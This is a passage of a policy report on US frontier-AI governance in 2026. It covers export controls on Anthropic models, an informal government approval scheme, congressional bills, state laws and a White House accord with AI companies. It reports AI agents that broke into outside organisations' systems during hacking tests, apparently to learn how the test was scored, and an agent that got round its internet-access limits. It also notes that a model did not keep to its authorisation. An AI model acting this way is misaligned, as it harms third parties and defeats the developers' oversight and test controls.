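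The idea behind Trump's instruction may have come from the NSA. According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. It had lost trust in Anthropic after the company gave access to Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

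The *Post*'s story made Amazon's tip look less important, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the paper. If the *Post*'s report is right, the jailbreak opened a policy window for a remedy that the NSA already had.

### Approval without a licensing law

OpenAI was due to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP, had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first request of its kind before a release. OpenAI complied the next day. On 8 July the administration allowed a broad launch.

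From then on, the most capable models needed government approval in practice, although no statute or published rule required it. Several officials share control over approval. The NSA's director decides which models the voluntary scheme covers, White House offices ask companies to wait, and the Commerce Secretary can impose a licence requirement on a company that refuses. This licensing power gives the requests their force. Export regulations let the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

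The June order's promise not to create mandatory licensing did not prevent any of this, because it limited only what that section of the order could authorise, and the controls on Fable were imposed under export law. It is doubtful that export law allows such controls. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write these powers for public software that people use over the internet. Courts have also treated published code as speech, as the appeals court did in Bernstein's case over encryption. Anthropic complied with the letter, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later without a court ruling on them.

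The administration finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August but kept them secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the scheme covered and who had access to the document. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* shows that the review was still legally voluntary in mid-November, when a bill to make it compulsory had just gone to committee.

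The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system. The Center is a strong critic of Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute has a similar complaint. Its *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no statute or published threshold limits what the executive can do. It also reports that Emil Michael, now a senior figure in the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate.

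Saying no was risky for a company because the Fable episode had shown that it could lose its best product within hours, while a lawsuit might take months. A defender of the system could argue that companies can still refuse, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on schedule and gone to court if Lutnick sent it a letter.

### Where each measure came from

| Date | Measure | Originator | What became of it |
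|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments | White House staff | Never binding |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | White House staff | Revoked in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | White House and Commerce Department | Survives as CAISI |
| October 2024 | National security memorandum | White House staff | Replaced in June 2026 |
| January 2025 | Revocation of Order 14110 | President | No reporting duty has replaced it |
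| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | White House advisers | Gave CAISI more work but no powers |
| February–March 2026 | Supply chain label for Anthropic | Defense Secretary | Challenged in court |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on frontier models | White House and Treasury | In force, with its framework secret |
| 5 June 2026 | Memorandum on AI in national security | White House, after the Pentagon's dispute | In force |
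| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | President, perhaps at the NSA's urging | Lifted after 18 days |

### Quiet influence or White House control

The NSA did part of the testing in 2024, and by June 2026 its director was deciding which models the government should examine. The agency gained this authority without a vote in Congress. Anthropic has promised government testers earlier access to its models, computing power, and its reports on hackers before it publishes them. An agency that sees every leading model early and tests it against a secret standard can greatly influence what companies build, even if it never forbids anything.

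Yet the NSA got its new authority from a presidential order, and the same president had scrapped his predecessor's order on his first day. The White House, rather than the NSA, asked OpenAI to wait. The White House was also divided. Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, clashed over who should lead the response, and Cairncross complained that the Treasury had become too involved. That quarrel would have mattered much less if the security agencies had been quietly in charge.

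On the public record, therefore, the White House appears to control whether the government tests models and what happens after a bad result. Agencies had more influence over the technical standard. They kept Fable off the market until they were satisfied with the repairs, and nothing suggests that Trump or Lutnick second-guessed them on those details. The NSA's role also grew when the main worry became cyberattacks, which it understands better than anyone in the White House. The limits of this influence are unclear because there is no public case of the White House allowing a model's release over the NSA's objections.

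### Verdict

1. *Agencies originate policy in quiet periods: fails.* Eight of the measures in the table count as major decisions, leaving out the voluntary commitments and the Action Plan. A security agency originated one of them, the label for Anthropic, and perhaps a second, the controls on Fable. Counting National Security Council staff as bureaucracy would add the 2024 memorandum, which is not enough to change the result.

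2. *Leaders' interventions cluster after crises: fails.* All these measures came before the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026. The nearest thing to an earlier crisis was Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. That falls within two years of the June order, but it was Mythos that moved the White House to act.

3. *The interventions change the course: holds.* Biden's order created a duty where none existed, and Trump's revocation ended it while BIS still had a rule in draft. The 2026 order reversed a hands-off policy. The controls on Fable would count as ratification if the NSA had already asked for them.

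4. *The resulting institutions last: fails so far.* Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months and the 2024 memorandum about 19. CAISI has survived a change of party, but it had no binding powers to lose, and the NSA has taken over part of its role. The surviving measures of 2026 have yet to face a new president.

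## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and Washington's response

Frontier AI caused its first clear crisis in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of a company other than the one testing them. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. Before the break-ins, leaders had acted on frontier AI mainly because of what models might do.

### The incidents

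Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier. OpenAI found on 20 July that the intruders were probably its own agents, which were taking a test of hacking skills and should have had no contact with outside systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

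On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Its agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Meta and Google have disclosed incidents too. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. By then some companies had paused part of their work, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace across the industry.

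The July break-in was sudden, became public within days, and harmed a real company, so it meets the definition of a crisis. Anthropic's earlier cases count from the day the company disclosed them, just as the surveillance that Snowden revealed counts from its disclosure. On its own, the September incident would be a borderline case of near-harm.

Nobody died or fell ill in the AI break-ins, unlike in the anthrax attacks or the pandemic. The closest comparison is the laboratory lapses of 2014, which were also containment failures that hurt nobody. The AI incidents spread further, because the agents reached outsiders' systems while the 2014 errors stayed within government laboratories. The White House stopped funding some virus research within four months of the 2014 lapses, but no comparable restriction on AI companies followed the break-ins.

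Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it was an outside victim. Had the agents damaged only OpenAI's own computers, the public might have heard nothing. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on reducing the risks of AI, complains that OpenAI has still not fully explained another incident, in which agents took over one of its research clusters. This weakness in fire-alarm oversight helps explain why so many of the proposals since July concern incident reports.

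New incidents continued through the summer and autumn, so a measure counts as a response here only if it addresses agents that exceed their developers' limits.

### Two civilian enforcers

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a civilian regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack cannot have caused the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

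The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the group coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, and prosecutors may have to notify it before opening an investigation or bringing charges. The memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. This focus fits the July break-in poorly, since no person appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The task force will also advise on legislation that promotes the technology "without burdensome regulation", a position the president already held.

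Neither step limits what an AI company may build or release. Both came from law enforcement agencies, but the FTC is not a security agency, and the Justice Department presented its task force as a way of carrying out the president's wishes.

### The president's accord with six companies

Trump rejected regulation while the incidents were still becoming public. In mid-September Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation.

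Six days later Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House to discuss AI's risks. He and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the document "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

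The accord has four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems or enter them in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The first layer responds to the summer's events. The other three resemble the checks public companies apply to their accounts.

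Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

The accord had no deadlines for two months, until administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December, and to announce a process for its internal controls by then. The companies committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

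The nuclear industry's private inspection body, INPO, worked much better when a regulator could close a plant, and no such regulator backs the accord. A company that ignored its auditor might fear export controls like those that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, but the accord does not provide for them.

Ordinary law could also give the promises some force. Arnold & Porter warns that a signatory that breaks its commitments could face a case for unfair or deceptive practices, and that a listed company could have trouble with the securities regulator if its public commitment misled investors. The FTC brings unfair and deceptive practices cases, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now also a vice chair of the president's AI task force. The official best placed to punish a broken promise is therefore helping to run a policy of trusting the companies.

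It is debatable whether the accord changed the government's course. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had "apparently" reversed direction since June, when Trump ordered a scheme for government scrutiny of new models. But the June scheme was also voluntary, and the accord did not replace it. Companies are still invited to submit models before release, and they have now also made promises about their internal work.

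### Executive Order 14434

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed the order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. The same article describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's public image, at a time when 71 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails.

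The order does not mention the accord or the break-ins. Its one provision with possible legal consequences gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation defining "super intelligence". If Congress adopted a definition broader or narrower than the current one for AI, the new definition could change which products existing laws cover. The order does not require the White House to publish the draft.

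This executive order was the president's most formal legal act after the break-ins, but it did the least to address them. Someone who simply counted the executive orders issued after July would include it as a response to the crisis.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the lunch, Trump had said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its vice chairs are Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

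Gold (2026) reported on 15 October, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that the task force had formally adopted its charter. The White House had not published the charter, but news organisations obtained a copy. It covers threats to water, energy, transport, finance and other services, and whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so the report is due in the first half of February 2027.

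The force can recommend rules, but no statute lets it make them. Clayton nonetheless described it on 17 October as "the cop on the beat". According to MeriTalk's account of the interview, he said of a company whose product hacks a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said the government had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its agents repair their systems, and that his group was considering mandatory reports. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the force as telling AI companies to report incidents, but no federal law currently requires them to do so.

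Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that a task force was no substitute for safeguards that Congress had authorised. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* cites a Politico report that the White House had not told several influential Republican senators about the plan beforehand.

### Why an intelligence chief?

Clayton's appointment could mean that the intelligence agencies have won control of AI policy. They had been asking for a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. In June, Trump let the NSA's director decide which models the voluntary testing scheme covers. Four months later, Clayton, who coordinates the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, took charge of AI as a whole.

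Clayton's career, however, suggests that his approach to AI comes from financial regulation rather than the intelligence agencies. He became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August 2026, only two months before Trump gave him the task force. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes more than two decades at a corporate law firm, then more than three years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and a period as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He cites the SEC and the Federal Reserve, which supervise companies and banks, as models for governing AI. If he had absorbed the intelligence agencies' view in those two months, he would probably have talked about secrecy and classified tests instead.

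All three vice chairs are Trump appointees, and they come from a consumer regulator, the Pentagon and the personnel office. The group answers to the president and Wiles. Trump wants it to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to what Trump had been saying for months.

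This evidence suggests that Trump chose Clayton because he was a manager Trump knew, not because he was running the intelligence agencies. The choice fits well with Krasner's argument that presidents govern through their appointments. The agencies may still gain from it, because Clayton will need facts about hacking and foreign AI, and his own staff can supply them faster than the personnel office can. The February report should give a better indication of the agencies' influence. A proposal for secret tests run by the NSA would suggest that the agencies supplied the content, while a proposal for audits and public disclosure would be more in line with Clayton's own background.

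### Congress investigates and drafts

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in early September. An inquiry can embarrass a company and force it to release documents, but it is not an intervention under this report's definition.

Members of both parties also proposed legislation. The table is based mainly on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

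| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would enforce it | Main powers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Introduced in June 2026, and Trahan is rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act | Senator Mark Warner (Democrat) | NIST, for testing | Tests to verify models, and a ban on software for bypassing safety controls | Proposed in July 2026 |
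| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | A new federal agency | A bar on releasing superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until the agency exists | Introduced in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representative Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Homeland Security Secretary | Orders to shut systems down after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to push for it |
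| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Courts | Lawsuits against those who develop or operate agents that hack | Proposed |

The FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal use matters because the Hugging Face agents were taking a test inside OpenAI. A review that starts shortly before release would probably have come too late to stop them. To use the bill's emergency power, however, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and an intrusion that hurt nobody might not qualify. The bill's duties to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing safety would have fit this case better.

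Warner's proposal gives the central role to NIST, which houses CAISI. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined a House bill with a similar name.

A bipartisan group of House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to gather information from its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, and to advise the rest of Congress. Unlike the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, it has no control over bills and no legal right to information, so it depends on what those contacts are willing to share.

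### Ideas that were there before July

Most of the main ideas predate the break-in. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, with incident reports, audits and the emergency power. In 2023 the companies promised outside tests, and the reporting duty in Biden's order was an early version of the disclosure that Clayton is now considering. Warner published his framework in the same month as the break-in, but it covers topics from model testing to retraining for workers, so his staff had almost certainly begun it before the break-in.

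After July, people mostly added to these proposals. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for language on containing AI systems in the FRONTIER Act and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's rewrite would widen the reports on safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes (Lau et al.). The Sanders and Casar bill departs most clearly from the earlier proposals, since it would stop some development altogether, but its supporters had worried about superintelligence long before agents entered Hugging Face.

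The event drew attention to existing proposals, which is close to what Kingdon found in health and transport. Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He advises people to draft good legislation now, because legislators will want something ready when the next shock comes. He has an interest in believing that shocks help his cause, but the timing supports him at least on the break-in, since interest in the FRONTIER Act's safety provisions grew after July.

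Congress has not yet passed any legislation since the break-ins. If Obernolte's bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

### What the elections changed

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. From January they will choose the committee chairs, who set hearings and can issue subpoenas. The Associated Press reported that the Republicans who ran Congress for the previous two years had concentrated on supporting innovation. Democrats have already listed companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject for investigation. Warner may become chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which would put him in a better position to press for his testing plan.

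The Democrats have not decided who would lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel, but some incoming committee chairs oppose one. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers, like the one Congress used for atomic energy. On 1 December his colleagues re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader instead, and Schumer has not taken a position.

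Claims that voters gave Congress a mandate on AI safety rest partly on an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, a voter who feared a higher electricity bill from a data centre would have given the same answer as one who feared an uncontrollable model. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that the buildings and their power use accounted for a good part of the concern. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against the Republicans.

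Polls about the technology itself give better evidence of public views on safety. In an AP-NORC survey in September, 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too fast. The answers don't show how many people would change their vote over this concern.

Even if all the Democrats agree, they will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. To override a veto, they would have to win over 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach, since Republicans such as Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action. He thinks an override is unlikely unless the rules are weak or there is another shock.

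Members of Congress also disagree about details, including whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which core ideas might reach a final bill. It is easier to find votes for cheaper electricity than for a power to stop a company's research. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on permits for data centres and their effect on household energy costs.

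A majority can partly work around a veto. It can put AI provisions into spending bills or the annual defence act, which a president finds hard to refuse. It can also give CAISI more money, question nominees and make executives testify under oath. These methods suit measures that Trump could tolerate. He would probably fight a power to suspend frontier models, even inside a defence bill, unless he had changed his mind.

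### Verdict

These verdicts are as of early December 2026, less than five months after the break-in.

1. *Agencies originate policy in quiet periods: not tested.* All the measures came during or after the crisis. The FTC's inquiry may have started earlier, but it sets no policy and the FTC is a civilian regulator.

2. *Leaders' interventions cluster after crises: mixed so far.* Trump created the Super Intelligence Force within three months and gave it the job of considering incident reports. The accord and the Senate inquiry do not count as interventions, and Executive Order 14434 does not address what happened. Congress has passed nothing, though it has until July 2028 under the two-year limit.

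3. *The interventions change the course: fails so far.* Trump favoured voluntary measures before July and has added more of them since. Mandatory incident reports would be a real change, and his own task force may recommend them in February.

4. *The resulting institutions last: undecided.* The Super Intelligence Force has a report to write and no statute to keep it going afterwards. The accord's first deadlines have not yet arrived.

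## The part played by companies and state legislatures

The companies that build frontier AI set the first limits on it after the July 2026 break-in. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. A non-binding White House accord followed six weeks later. California, New York and Illinois passed the main American laws on frontier AI. A history that covered only federal agencies and national leaders would leave out both the companies' limits and the state laws.

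Companies also have more of the expertise in frontier AI than they had in atomic energy or encryption in the early years of those technologies. In theories of delegation, the agency knows more than the political leaders, but with frontier AI both usually know less than the companies.

### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

In 2019, Leung modelled the politics of technologies that have uses across the economy and also affect national security. Her model has three actors. The state, by which she meant the national government, wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit. Researchers in universities and non-profit institutions want to pursue their research.

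The power of the state, firms and researchers depends on research funding, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern. The state and firms can pay for research, while researchers depend on outside funding. All three can innovate, but firms get better at it as the technology matures, and the other two fall behind. The state can change national law, which firms and researchers have to obey. Public concern limits what the state and firms can do, and researchers can use it to put pressure on both.

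In the first of the model's three phases, governments fund most of the research, which universities and government laboratories carry out. Firms take over in the second phase, when products spread and armed forces become interested. In the third, a few large firms dominate the market and come into conflict with the state. A sudden event, such as a widely reported failure or misuse, typically starts this phase by frightening the public and giving the state a reason to regulate. This pattern resembles the second prediction of the common account, although Leung allowed that the third phase could start without such an event.

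In 2019, Leung placed AI in the second phase. Many people thought at the time that AI firms were too big to regulate and that their employees could stop them from working with the military. She expected the opposite because she deliberately extrapolated from patterns in aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography.

### How her predictions have fared

Her prediction about export controls was the most accurate. When she wrote, the Commerce Department had only asked for comments on controlling AI technologies, but three years later BIS restricted AI chips. She also expected the government to limit researchers through "deemed export" rules. The letter that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026 used those rules and covered the company's own foreign staff. The model does not explain why Trump then let Nvidia sell much better chips to China. It treats the state as a single actor, so it leaves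 out disputes like the one between the Treasury and Commerce.

Leung also predicted tighter legislation, and AI companies are subject to more laws than in 2019. But Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. The new duties came from state legislatures, which Leung's model omits because it treats the national government as the only lawmaker.

Leung expected some firms to work with the military and others to refuse. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let its contract end. Leung thought this might prove an exception, and that firms with less to fear from public opinion, such as traditional defence contractors, would supply the Pentagon. By July 2025, however, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, among the most visible AI companies in the world, had all accepted Pentagon contracts.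 She was right that pressure on firms would grow. When Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its models in 2026, the government labelled it a supply chain risk, a penalty Google had not faced over Maven.

The prediction that researchers would lose influence is harder to judge, partly because Leung's definition of researchers excludes company employees, who make up most of her examples. Employees at Amazon and Microsoft protested against government contracts in 2018, but both companies kept the contracts. Since then, outside evaluators have gained a larger role. METR, for example, published its own account of the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers may therefore have less influence over whom companies sell to, but more over what the public learns about the models.

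The timing fits Leung's model less well. In the model, a crisis usually starts the conflict between the state and firms, but the conflict over AI began before any clear crisis, with BIS's chip export controls in 2022 and California's first frontier AI law in 2025. Rivalry with China probably explains the chip controls.

### Competence or control

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer a reason why the US government keeps changing how it deals with technology companies. The government wants both better technology and control over its use, but cannot fully have both. If it leaves companies alone, it gets better technology but has less say over who uses it and for what. Tight control sacrifices some of the skill and speed that made the companies useful.

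Two things determine how much control a government gives up to companies. Officials fall behind when technology changes quickly and have to give companies more freedom, but leaders want more control when rivalry with another power is strong. The study traces both effects through American work on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone switches them on.

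| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building: the government pooled its research with companies and universities |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation: it funded companies and let them write most of their own rules |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Centralised capacity-building: it expanded the Pentagon's own research and AI offices |
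| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Hard regulation: it relied on companies but bound them with contracts, checks and export bans |

Each approach led to complaints that prompted the next. Under soft regulation, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in a huge programme of networked vehicles, which made the company hard to supervise, and the programme was eventually cancelled. The Pentagon then tried to build more expertise of its own, but companies outbid it for talented staff. Johansen and Kruck conclude that no arrangement lasts, because leaders soon miss whatever they gave up. They also found that the changes did not follow elections. Soft regulation continued from George W. Bush into Barack Obama's first term, and the Pentagon's effort to build its own capacity began under Obama and peaked under Trump.

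The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because four periods in one country are few cases for testing a theory with two causes, and the classification of the third is doubtful. The study rates technological change in the mid to late 2010s as moderate, mainly because the number of AI patents levelled off. But OpenAI reported in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. If change was strong in those years, the theory should have predicted hard regulation.

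Events since January 2025 fit the study's claim about instability better than its claim about which approach governments choose. Under the theory, hard regulation should have continued, because technology was moving fast and rivalry with China was intense. Instead, Trump revoked companies' duty to report on large models on his first day back in office. By June 2026 he was using export law and contract terms to control the same companies. The theory concerns military innovation, so it covers the contract terms but may only partly cover the reporting duty.

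If Johansen and Kruck are even roughly right, agencies are unlikely to control policy in this field for long, stable periods. They count three changes in the government's approach over about three decades, none of which needed a crisis. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dates from 1958 and has survived every change, but its survival is weak evidence of who sets policy, because leaders repeatedly changed what they wanted from it.

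### What companies decided for themselves

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic named dangerous abilities that would require stronger safeguards and promised to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 the company, which needed no outside approval, rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

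Six months later Anthropic did pause some of its work. After finding that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, it halted outside evaluations of the models' hacking skills. For several weeks it also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

In August OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the training incident of 20 September, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in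 internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions restricted frontier AI more than anything Washington did in the three months after the break-in. They also show that a company can act against its immediate commercial interest. But OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders had few ways to check.

The companies also faced legal and political constraints. Hacking laws apply to them, their victims can sue, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown in June that he could take a model offline within hours with a letter. It is unclear how much these risks influenced the pauses, but a company that feared another such letter had good reason to stop before the government told it to.

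Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to extend this restraint to the whole industry. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

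Embedded evaluators could see problems in internal tests, long before a model's release. But the promise has no legal force, and a company could in principle limit what evaluators see or ask them to leave. Coordinating the pace of development is harder. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, which is the problem behind Anthropic's February rewrite. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, so coordination probably needs a government's help.

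### State laws and the dates of crises

The California legislature's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Legislators passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after several large technology companies objected. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape a milder bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December, and Illinois's SB 315 followed in July 2026.

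The three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used in his 2023 order, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit as well. A company there must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

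| Law | Date | Timing in relation to crises |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | No earlier AI crisis |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Passed by legislators in June, and signed a month after Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used Claude |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in May 2026, signed on 6 July | Signed ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
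| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 2026 | Two months after the break-in |

The dates are evidence against the claim that legislatures act mainly after crises. Only SB 813 and AB 1405 came after the break-in, and legislators had already introduced both in early 2025, so the break-in did not give the sponsors the idea.

Illinois is a less clear case than its date suggests, because its sponsors pointed to real harms. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes Representative Daniel Didech, who mentioned an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI. Either could count as a crisis. But the law defines a catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, so most mass shootings would not meet that threshold. Its requirement to report on cyberattack risks fits the utility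 attack better. Most of the law's text follows the California and New York laws, which suggests these events helped Didech argue for the bill but did little to shape it.

The sponsors' other explanation was that Congress had not acted. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, said Illinois was not willing to wait. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made the same argument about states in general at a debate in December. If they are right, a long period of inaction in Congress can itself cause states to legislate.

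Companies helped make these laws. Anthropic supported SB 315 and sent representatives to the signing. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI also endorsed the bill and, on the day it passed the Illinois House, published its own framework to match the three states' requirements. TechNet, an industry group, objected to the bill's audits. The largest developers had less reason to object because they already published safety policies, and similar laws in three states are easier to follow than three different ones.

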